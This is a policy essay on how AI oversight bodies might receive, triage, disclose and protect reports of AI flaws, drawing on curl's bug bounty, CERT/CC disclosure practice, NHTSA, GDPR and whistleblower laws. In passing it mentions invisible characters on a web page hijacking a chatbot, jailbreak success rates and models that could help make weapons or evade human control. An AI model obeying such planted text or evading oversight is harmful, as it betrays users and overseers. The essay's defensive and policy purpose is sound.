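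Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of a small security team for half an hour to three hours each. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that the share of submissions that proved to be real vulnerabilities had once been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Ending the payments removed a reason to send guesses, but it also removed the income of honest researchers who find flaws for a living. Most AI oversight bodies would not face this choice, because they don't pay for reports. They will still receive machine-written reports from people who want attention or who sincerely believe what a chatbot told them. In one complaint that Gizmodo printed, a self-described researcher reported that ChatGPT had "admitted" to being dangerous, which is not evidence that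 it was.

AI can also find real flaws. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with AI tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. As such tools find more real flaws, the main limit can shift from how many reports a project can check to how many flaws it can fix.

Faster intake does not help when repair is the bottleneck. If developers receive 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60, they will have 480 unfixed flaws after a year, however well the oversight body triages the reports. Staff can help by grouping flaws that have the same cause, so that one repair fixes several. They can also ask researchers to include prompts that developers can use to test their fixes.

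### Ways to reduce the load

Every method of reducing the number of reports people must read will exclude some honest reporters, and a competitor who wants to damage a rival can get around most of these methods.

| Remedy | Honest reporters it could exclude | How a competitor could abuse the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | Someone whose report resembles others but describes a different flaw | Reword one false report hundreds of times so that each looks separate |
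| Requiring a runnable demonstration | Ordinary users, relatives, and anyone who saw a rare failure once | Pay specialists to demonstrate many trivial flaws |
| Reputation scores | First-time and anonymous reporters | Build a good record with minor true reports, then send a serious false one |
| Limits on reports per person | A researcher who finds many flaws, or a charity reporting for many people | Open many accounts |
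| Fees | People who are poor or have no way to pay online | Pay the fees |
| AI screening | People who write in an unusual way, and those who report a new kind of problem | Write reports that the screening model is likely to rank highly |

Merging duplicates does the least harm if staff link similar reports and keep each original. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many is an open problem. An oversight body can do both, giving the specialist a single case and counting each report separately in its statistics. It should first check whether one person reported the same flaw through several channels, which researchers often have to do.

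Requiring a runnable demonstration is the best way to handle reports like those curl received. A maintainer can ask for a short program that triggers the flaw, and a computer can run it before anyone reads the report. An AI oversight body could likewise rerun a researcher's prompts automatically, using an isolated computer in case the submitted file is itself an attack. But the mother in Utah could not have demonstrated what weeks of conversation had done to her son, so the body should require demonstrations only for technical attacks.

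Reputation scores are useful for deciding whose technical reports to test first, as long as staff still read every newcomer's report.

Fees are the worst of these remedies. At $20 a report, a competitor could send 1,000 false reports for $20,000, a trivial sum for a large company, while a student who had found a real flaw might decide not to report it. A daily limit does less damage, as long as researchers and charities can ask for an exemption and the limit doesn't apply to reports of immediate danger.

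### Screening reports with AI

AI screening may be unavoidable if machine-written reports become common. At ten minutes a report, an oversight body that receives 10,000 honest reports a year needs about one full-time reader. If 100,000 machine-written reports arrived as well, it would need about 11. Suppose a screening model sets aside 95% of the machine-written reports and wrongly sets aside 2% of the honest ones. The body would then need about one and a half readers for the remaining 14,800. If 50 of the honest reports were serious, the model would set aside one of them a year on average.

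That trade-off might be worthwhile, but the figures are invented and the real losses could be much higher. In the hospital trial, when the software first grouped the 467 comments, it labelled 148 of them as noise, even though they clearly contained safety information. The results improved after the researchers removed irrelevant comments and ran the software again. They also found that a language model could summarise the groups reasonably well. This suggests that AI is better suited to organising reports than to discarding them.

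A screening model should not reject a report because AI seems to have written it. Many honest people use a chatbot to improve their writing, especially in a second language. The complaint from Washington State is presented as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. A filter for machine-written text might have discarded it, although a user who relies on ChatGPT to describe a breakdown may be the kind of person the FTC needed to hear from.

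The model should look for checkable faults instead, such as a reference to a product that does not exist or a demonstration that fails to run. If it finds one, it should only move the report down the queue. Staff should read a sample of the lowest-ranked reports and every report that mentions an immediate danger.

### Campaigns by competitors

A competitor could trigger a statistical warning with only a few false reports. In the earlier example, a model with a normal mix of complaints would have about seven reports of self-harm in 1,000. Seven more, all false, would raise its reporting ratio above 2 and satisfy the rule from drug safety. A developer could also hide a real problem by arranging thousands of harmless complaints about its own product, which would lower the ratio as the angry customers' complaints did.

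Campaigns often leave traces, such as a burst of reports within a few hours, repeated phrases, or little detail about what happened. None of these proves dishonesty. A patients' group may give its members a template and ask them to report a problem on the same day, and every report could still be true. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to game a reporting system are a serious concern, and that only experience with a real system will show how common such attempts are.

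The best defence against false reports is to check a random sample before acting on a pattern. If 100 people report the same behaviour, staff could pick 20 at random, ask them for the saved conversation and, with their permission, ask the developer to confirm it took place. If all 20 are genuine, the body can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the reports are false. It should treat a report with a missing conversation as unconfirmed rather than false, because people delete conversations. FedScoop quotes a grieving parent who deleted every conversation after a disturbing exchange with ChatGPT but had kept screenshots.

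An oversight body should ask reporters to declare any commercial interest, but it should test a competitor's claims about a model as it would anyone else's. Rival developers have the skill to find serious flaws and a strong motive to look for them, so their reports may be true.

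## Who should be told about a report, and when

An oversight body can rarely fix a flaw itself, so it has to tell someone who can. It may also need to tell other developers, other authorities, the public and the person who sent the report. Telling too few people leaves the flaw open, but if too many people know too soon, someone may exploit it before a fix exists.

### How coordinated disclosure works

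Software security professionals handle this problem with coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing it after an agreed time. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has used a default period of 45 days since October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and its guide for reporters describe the process:

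1. A researcher reports a flaw. Staff try to verify it and decide whether to help. They may turn down a valid report because it is minor or they lack time.
2. Staff send the report to the product's maker as soon as they can.
3. If the maker replies, they help it develop and test a fix, and warn other companies that use the product in their own. If the maker doesn't reply, they try to warn those companies anyway and send the maker a reminder.
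4. One or two weeks before publication, they show a draft to the maker and the researcher.
5. On the agreed date they publish the flaw, with a fix if there is one. If the maker disputes their assessment, they publish its statement too.

CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It allows more time if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The researcher can still publish at any time, so the arrangement depends on researchers believing that it works. CERT/CC argues that without the arrangement, many would publish immediately to force makers to act.

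The 45 days start from the initial report under the policy, but from the first attempt to contact the maker under CERT/CC's guide. The two dates could be weeks apart if a report waits in a queue, so an AI oversight body should choose one as the start date and tell both the reporter and the maker.

People have argued from the start about how long the period should be. A critic quoted by Government Technology objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Some organisations allow much longer, including the security firm VulnCheck, whose *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days. The right length depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If that chance is 1% a day, it reaches 36% after 45 days and 70% after 120. AI tools that search for flaws probably raise the daily chance, which favours a shorter wait.

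How long the oversight body should wait also depends on how the developer distributes its model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone in an afternoon, so 45 days may be far more than it needs. But if people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change their copies, and some will never be fixed however long the oversight body waits.

### Flaws that many models share

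A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, but developers seldom share reports with each other. Researchers can warn them all with a single form in FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built. The system suggests recipients based on the answers in the form, and the researcher chooses among dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Researchers who prefer to contact people themselves can download the finished report without sending it to anyone.

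An oversight body could tell several developers about a flaw, but each extra recipient could leak it. If each developer has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw before the publication date, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five developers and 33% with 20. Staff can tell fewer developers by first trying the reported prompt on each company's chatbot and telling only the companies whose chatbots fail. They should still warn a developer whose unreleased models are likely to have the flaw, since outsiders can't test those models.

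All the developers also need the same publication date. Otherwise, the first to announce a fix will reveal the flaw in everyone else's products. If 19 developers are ready and one isn't, the body has to decide whether protecting that company's users justifies delaying publication for everyone else. A short extension is reasonable if the company can show progress, but a company that has ignored every message shouldn't get one.

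### Incomplete fixes and dangerous details

Unlike many software patches, an update to an AI model may make a bad answer rarer without eliminating it. Suppose an update reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 1%. Someone who tries 300 times still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The oversight body and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what success rate counts as fixed, and the published notice should give the rate before and after the update.

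The effects of publication also depend on the flaw. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but patients who hear about it can check the dose elsewhere. Waiting 45 days to warn them would protect only the developer's reputation. However, a method for getting help with a biological weapon could be dangerous for years, because it may keep working on models that people have already downloaded.

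The schedule below is an illustration based on three reports from earlier examples.

| Report | Whom to tell first | When to warn the public | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters on a web page control a chatbot | Developers whose chatbots fail the test | When they have a fix, or after 45 days | The working attack, until most chatbots resist it |
| A companion app stops offering a helpline after an hour | The app's maker and the model's developer | Within days of confirming it, fixed or not | The user's conversation |
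| A model gives useful help with a biological weapon | The developer and biosecurity officials | After a block works, and only in general terms | The prompts and answers, permanently |

In the third case, the developer knows that nobody will publish the details, which removes the main pressure on it to act. The oversight body needs to replace the threat of publication with another deadline. For example, it could tell the developer that if the block isn't working within seven days, the file will go to an authority that can restrict the model.

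### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) applies the same idea to what a model can do, even when it works as designed. A "dual-use capability" is one that seriously threatens public safety, such as helping non-experts make weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and sets out three roles. "Finders", who may be developers, hired testers, independent researchers or government staff, discover the capability and report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports. "Defenders", including government agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order, then reduce the danger.

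In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the finding, and federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses so they can be repaired. A year later, a hostile country has a similar model, but most of the weaknesses it could have used are gone.

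The case for a single coordinator is that people would know where to report, and companies would deal with one office instead of a dozen. It could also pass warnings between competitors, who worry that sharing test results directly would expose trade secrets or break antitrust law. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, which works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports, each would get a little over three working days of one employee's time.

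Nobody has built this office. The proposal was partly a response to a presidential order that required developers to report some test results, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Several newer systems do parts of the job.

| System | What it covers | Who can report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US coordinator | Dangerous capabilities of AI models | Developers and outsiders | The coordinator, then defenders |
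| FLARE-AI | Any AI flaw | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities | Mainly industry, so far | US government and its partners |
| EU single reporting platform | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products | Manufacturers, so far | A national response team and ENISA |

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in July to receive and rank software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. Reports enter through a system run by CERT/CC. Gold Eagle uses AI to find and sort flaws in ordinary software, so the name "AI clearinghouse" can mislead. A researcher who discovers that a model can help make a weapon would be reporting a different kind of problem. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note on the launch by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, states that the system was not available for public use.

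Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were divided about Gold Eagle, the clearing house in the title. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, thought it could be valuable if it confirmed findings, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs another security company, expected most people to keep reporting to a product's maker first and to use the clearing house only for flaws that needed national coordination.

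The European Union's platform began operating on 11 September 2026. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and fuller information within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer files each notification only once, and a national response team and ENISA normally receive it at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

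The law behind the platform also lets anyone voluntarily report vulnerabilities and near misses, but ENISA will add that function in a later phase. Until then, independent researchers can't report through the platform, though it is a good model for sharing reports between countries.

### When to delay telling the developer

An oversight body should normally tell the developer about a credible flaw as soon as it can. Most developers want to fix their models, and users remain exposed to the flaw while the body waits. Waiting may also postpone the developer's own reporting deadline.

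If staff suspect that a developer is concealing a problem, they have a reason to delay telling it about a report. Suppose a researcher shows that a developer's published safety results don't match the model's behaviour, and has emails suggesting that the company knew. If staff forward the report and emails immediately, the company could change the model and delete the records. Staff should first run their own tests and save the model's answers. They can then send the developer the findings with a demand that it preserve its logs. A body without the power to demand records should speak to an authority that has it, such as a state attorney general, before contacting the company.

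A developer might also work out who sent a report from its details, even if staff remove the name. The best solution is often for staff to reproduce the behaviour with different prompts and a different account, then report it as the body's own finding. If only the original conversation proves the problem, staff should ask the reporter before sending it.

Any delay in telling the developer needs a limit, because suspicion of concealment is easy to claim and hard to disprove. A senior official could approve a delay of up to 72 hours, record the reason and review the delay each day. If someone is in immediate danger, staff should tell the developer enough to stop the harm but leave out the evidence of concealment.

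### Passing a report to another authority

Many reports will reach the wrong authority. According to the European Commission, the European AI Office needs a complainant's consent before it refers a complaint to a national market surveillance authority or a body that protects fundamental rights.

Asking for consent is sensible because the complaint includes the person's name and may describe their health or work. They may trust an office in Brussels but not an agency in their own country. However, the complaint can stall if the person doesn't answer the email. An oversight body could avoid this by asking on the original form, with separate boxes for sharing the whole report and sharing it without the person's name. If lives are at risk and the person can't be reached, staff should be able to pass on only the facts about the model, where the law allows it.

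Among security agencies, by contrast, the national team that receives a notification through the EU platform must share it with the others without delay, unless there are justified cybersecurity grounds for waiting. The European Commission adopted detailed rules on those grounds in December 2025. Automatic sharing is easier to justify in this system because companies have a legal duty to file the reports.

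A referral can also get lost, as the crash investigators' report on the Cobalt did inside NHTSA. To prevent this, the first authority should keep a case open until a named person at the second confirms receipt. It should then tell the reporter whom to contact. If the second authority declines the case, it should send the case back with a reason.

### Three duties to answer

Most people who report a dangerous AI model have no right to an answer. The Commission's description of the AI Office's complaints tool, for example, gives no deadline for a decision. Three older systems show what a stronger duty to reply might look like.

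| Duty | Who can use it | Deadline | Can they go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's defect petitions | Anyone | 120 days to grant or deny the petition | Yes over delay, in principle; not over a refusal to investigate |
| EU data protection complaints | People whose personal data is involved | Three months to report progress or an outcome | Yes, over silence or the decision |
| UK super-complaints on consumer markets | Consumer groups the government has designated | 90 days to publish a response | Yes, through judicial review |

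Car owners can send NHTSA a complaint about one incident, or a petition with evidence that many vehicles share a defect. Only a petition requires NHTSA to make a decision. If NHTSA denies the petition, it must publish its reasons within 45 days of deciding. Nobody filed a petition about General Motors' ignition switches, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2014), so the thousands of complaints NHTSA received about GM's small cars never triggered this duty.

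The Associated Press found that NHTSA missed the 120-day deadline on 12 of the 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010. In eight cases, the agency took more than a year to open an investigation or close the case. NHTSA replied that most petitions lacked enough data and that a thorough review often took longer than 120 days.

The delays continued. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) that petitions in a sample from 2018 and 2019 stayed open for an average of 339 days. One person waited 695 days for a refusal. Once NHTSA had refused a petition, it published the refusal on time.

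NHTSA faces no penalty for deciding late. Under federal law, people can ask a court to order an overdue decision, but a lawsuit is expensive and can't make the agency grant the request. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court held that it could not review NHTSA's refusal to investigate a defect.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives complainants a stronger position. Article 78 lets them go to court to challenge the authority's decision, or if the authority doesn't handle their complaint or tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts must be able to review such decisions fully. In 2024, it ruled that an authority need not impose a fine or other remedy for every breach.

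Even so, a letter saying that work continues can satisfy the three-month rule while the case goes on for years. The privacy group noyb complained about Spotify in January 2019 and later sued the Swedish authority for failing to decide. The authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, in June 2023, more than four years after the complaint. The lawsuit may have helped.

British regulators answered the best-known super-complaints faster. In September 2018, Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority that companies were overcharging loyal customers, and the authority published its response 82 days later. The Payment Systems Regulator took 84 days to answer a 2016 super-complaint from the consumer group Which? about bank transfer scams. Both responses met the 90-day limit, which doesn't apply to the separate system for complaints about the police. That system's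 first case, about police sharing victims' details with immigration officials, took two years.

The British deadline is probably easier to meet because only designated groups can use the system, and they send few complaints, with the evidence already organised. The authority also only has to say what it proposes to do and why. A similar right could work well for AI. For example, a patients' group could collect accounts of a chatbot's bad medical advice and demand a public answer, which no single patient could obtain. But this could not be the only way to get an answer, because a lone researcher may have found something that no group has noticed.

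### What answering would cost

The main objection to these duties is that they take staff away from urgent work. NHTSA's experience gives this some support. Its staff told the inspector general that an unprecedented increase in correspondence had overwhelmed them, and that some refusals were late because managers needed more time to word them tactfully. A legal deadline can also distort priorities, since staff may handle a weak petition on its 119th day before yesterday's report of a dangerous problem.

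The staff time needed to answer reporters depends on what kind of answer each one gets. Suppose an oversight body receives 10,000 reports a year and sends 543 of them to specialists, as in the earlier example. Spending half an hour writing to every reporter would take 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time employees. Writing individually only to the 543 would take one employee about 36 working days. The others could get a standard message saying that staff had read their report, would keep it on file and would search it for patterns.

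The benefits of telling people that their report has been closed, and why, seem to outweigh the drawbacks. They can then object or send better evidence. If the SEC's staff had explained in writing why they doubted Harry Markopolos's warning about Madoff, he could have answered them. Having to write down a reason might also have made it harder for staff to drop the case without one.

An AI oversight body could promise to acknowledge each report immediately and to tell its sender within 20 working days whether it will investigate. If it does, it could send an update every three months and a short explanation at the end. The deadlines should apply only to these messages, because the body should prioritize its investigations by danger alone. If it misses a deadline, a court or ombudsman should be able to order it to reply, but not tell it which cases to investigate. In an emergency, the body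 could announce publicly that it is suspending the deadlines for a fixed period.

Staff will sometimes have to give vague answers to the person who filed a report, because they can't discuss a developer's trade secrets or an active investigation. But they can usually say whether they reproduced the behaviour and whether the case is still open.

### Publishing complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further than most authorities by publishing individual complaints. It sends each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond but can take up to 60 days in complicated cases. The complaint appears in a public database once the company has responded or the 15 days have passed. Since 2015, the Bureau has also published people's own descriptions of what happened, if they consent, with personal details removed. The company can add a public reply chosen from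 a standard list.

Banks and their trade groups object that the Bureau publishes accusations without establishing that they are true. They also point out that large companies attract more complaints because they have more customers. Credit-reporting companies add that firms offering to repair people's credit records submit complaints in bulk. The Bureau mainly responds by warning that the complaints are not a statistical sample. Consumer groups reply that people can judge the accounts for themselves, and that companies handle complaints more carefully when the public can see how they responded.

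The database has survived political opposition, but a director could still stop publishing individual complaints. The law requires the Bureau to collect complaints and report on them to Congress, while publishing each one is the Bureau's own policy. In 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then the Bureau's acting director, compared the database to the review site Yelp and argued that the law did not require him to run one. His successor kept it in 2019 and added more prominent warnings. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff, which led to a long court battle.

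An AI oversight body should not copy the database exactly, because a description of a breakdown could identify the person who had it even without a name, and a description of a jailbreak could teach it to others. The body could instead publish a short entry for each report that a specialist has checked, giving the product, the type of problem, the date and the result, such as "reproduced in 3 of 50 attempts". The developer could have 15 days to add a reply, and if it sent none, the body would note that in the entry. This would answer the objection about unverified accusations, and it would give even a body that cannot issue fines some influence over a developer that ignored it.

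For the remaining reports, the body would publish only totals. The public would still get more information than the FTC volunteered about the ChatGPT complaints it received.

### California's first yearly report

California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the state legislature on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

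The first report may contain very little. If the office has reviewed only one or two incidents, almost any detail could identify the developer. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the year's best-known AI incidents, may not appear, because it fell below the reporting threshold.

The yearly report could also leave out reports from the public, because it covers incidents that the office has reviewed and the law lets the office leave public reports unreviewed. Someone could send a serious warning through the portal, hear nothing and not see it reflected in the published figures. If the legislature sees a low number, it won't know whether few people reported incidents, few reports met the definition or nobody read the reports.

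The office could make this clear by adding a few figures that reveal no secrets: how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how many of each it reviewed, how many it passed to another authority, and how long people waited for a first reply.

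## How to protect people who report

Some people who find a dangerous flaw will keep quiet because the developer controls something they need, such as a researcher's access to the model. Others will keep quiet because they could be sued, and a small charity may not survive a lawsuit that a large company could easily afford. An oversight body that wants their reports has to reduce these risks, or at least describe them honestly.

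### What an outsider can lose

The easiest thing for a developer to take away from someone who reports a problem is their account. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its software would copy film stills. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the bans in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 and connected them to results Southen had already posted. Midjourney does not seem to have explained the bans publicly, but it warned in its terms that it would recover money from users who knowingly infringed copyright.

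In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to people who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, accusing them of trying to get around its safeguards. Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla, got one and complained that it hindered safety testing. OpenAI had already said that it hid the reasoning partly so it could monitor the model and partly for competitive reasons.

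Researchers who lose their accounts can also lose access to data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising, which also cut them off from its advertising archive. Facebook said the researchers' browser extension collected data in breach of its terms, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

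Retaliation through lost contracts or funding leaves less evidence. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had closed her project to please donors connected to Facebook's parent company. Harvard denied this and said the project had no faculty member to lead it.

People who report can also lose their privacy. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plans. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called subpoenas a normal part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode had filed a brief in that case, but the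 Midas Project, which was also subpoenaed, said it had played no part in the case.

A lawsuit costs money even if the reporter wins. Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, alleging that the group had collected data improperly and driven advertisers away. A federal judge dismissed the case eight months later, writing that X was punishing the center for its speech.

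These cases do not show how common retaliation is, since people who quietly lose a contract may never mention it. Several also concern social media rather than AI models. Most of the companies gave a plausible reason for their actions, and a ban for breaking the terms of use looks much the same whether or not it was retaliation for the research. A law against retaliation therefore has to specify who must prove the motive.

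### Whom whistleblower laws cover

Employees often have more to lose than outsiders. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" in firing three researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Legislators usually write whistleblower laws for people in this position, so the laws protect jobs and contracts.

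The EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, confidentiality was their main safeguard, according to Pingen. The directive applies only to information acquired in a "work-related context". It covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier.

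The definition of a work-related context requires that the person learned of the breach through work and could suffer retaliation within that work. An ordinary user meets neither condition. According to the directive's preamble, "ordinary complainants" do not need this protection because they do not depend on the company for their living.

A university researcher is harder to classify. She tests models as part of her job, so she learns of the breach through work. If the developer funds her laboratory or gives her special access, the developer could also retaliate against that work. If she used an ordinary subscription, a court might well treat her as an ordinary complainant. The directive clearly covers a tester whom the developer pays.

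California's SB 53 is narrower, though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that it has two levels of protection. The law protects any employee of a developer who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, such as an incident that the developer failed to report. If a danger involves no violation, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are protected, and only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this group includes most people who work on security or only a small safety team.

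Neither group includes contractors or outside evaluators. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the text in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. A California Assembly analysis lists removing contractors among the changes. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

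Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the compromise, telling San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the law unfairly against companies, which were worried about trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press but weaker for confidential reports to a public authority, since SB 53 already keeps those out of public records.

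Critics also doubt that the penalties will deter a large developer. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue, but lawyers disagree about what they could recover if they won. LawAI expects that they could get damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive cases.

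The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress about a breach of federal law. It would also cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights.

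However, the bill restrains only an employer, meaning whoever pays the person for the work. It might stop a university from dismissing a researcher to please a developer, but it would not stop the developer from closing her account. It would protect a tester employed by an evaluation firm against the firm, but the developer could still end the firm's contract.

| Law | Ordinary user | University researcher | Tester paid directly by the developer |
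|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | No | Unclear; more likely if the developer funds or hosts the work | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No | No, unless a court treats the tester as an employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | No | Only against the university | Yes |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes another proposal, which covers only people who disclose wrongdoing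 at their current or former workplaces.

Testers therefore lose protection as they become more independent. Bommasani and colleagues value outside evaluators partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer, but a person needs such ties to be covered by these laws.

California's health care law is a better model for outsiders, because it protects patients as well as staff who complain about unsafe care. If a hospital treats a patient worse within 180 days of a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise. An AI law could likewise presume retaliation if a developer closes an account, withdraws data or cancels funding within 180 days of learning about a report.

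A developer could still close the account of someone who filed a report if its records showed that the user was writing malware to sell, or that the developer routinely banned people for the same conduct. Developers would object that a criminal could file a report to protect an account, but the presumption would matter mainly when a developer had no such record.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

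Until the law covers outsiders, their best protection is often that the developer does not know who they are. A report is anonymous if the oversight body does not know the reporter's name, and confidential if the body knows the name but does not tell anyone else.

Anonymity still protects a reporter if a hacker steals the body's files, a court orders the body to hand them over or an employee gossips. But staff can't phone an anonymous reporter, judge her expertise or easily help her prove retaliation. They can do all of this if she gives her name in confidence, but then she has to trust the institution to protect it. The EU directive normally requires the reporter's consent before an authority reveals her name, but it makes an exception when the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. A reporting form should state such exceptions and not promise complete secrecy.

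A two-way anonymous inbox avoids the main disadvantage of anonymity, because staff can still ask questions. It typically works like this:

1. The reporter submits a report through a web page without giving a name or email address.
2. The software creates a random code and shows it to the reporter once.
3. Staff read the report and leave their questions in the inbox.
4. The reporter returns to the page, enters the code, and reads and answers the questions.

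The European AI Office's whistleblower tool has an inbox of this kind. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Outsiders have to use the complaints tool instead, but the whistleblower software could serve them too.

If people lose the inbox code, staff can't reach them. If they use an employer's computer, the employer may see which page they visited. The body's own web server may also record their internet addresses, so staff should turn that logging off before they advertise the channel as anonymous.

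### How a chat transcript reveals its author

A report about an AI model can identify the person who made it more easily than most complaints can, because the developer may have its own copy of the evidence. If an oversight body forwards a transcript, the developer can search its logs for any unusual sentence and find the account, which may be linked to a name, a phone number and a payment card.

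Removing the transcript from a report may not be enough to hide who sent it. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. If the report gives the time to the minute, about 7,000 conversations match. If it also gives a country with 1% of the users, about 70 match. If only one conversation in 100 is about the reported subject, probably just one person fits. If the report instead gave only the subject, the month and a continent with 20% of the users, about 600,000 conversations would match.

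| Detail | How it can identify someone | What to send instead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The developer can search for it | Prompts that staff wrote to produce the same behaviour |
| Time and place | Few users may match both | The month and a large region |
| Session identifier, shared link or account name | It leads directly to the account | Nothing, unless the reporter agrees |
| Screenshots and files | They may show settings or contain hidden data about the device | A typed description |
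| Facts the chatbot remembered | They may mention a job, an illness or a relative | A general description |
| Exact number of attempts | It may match one tester's records | A rounded success rate |

Each change protects the reporter but makes the report less useful to the developer. When the behaviour is rare, staff may have to find the original conversation in the developer's logs. A body with the power to demand records could ask for all of one week's conversations in which the companion app stopped offering a helpline, with names removed. It could then find the reporter's conversation without telling the developer which one it wanted.

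### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has relied on confidential reports for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

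The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their regulator, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA funded NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976.

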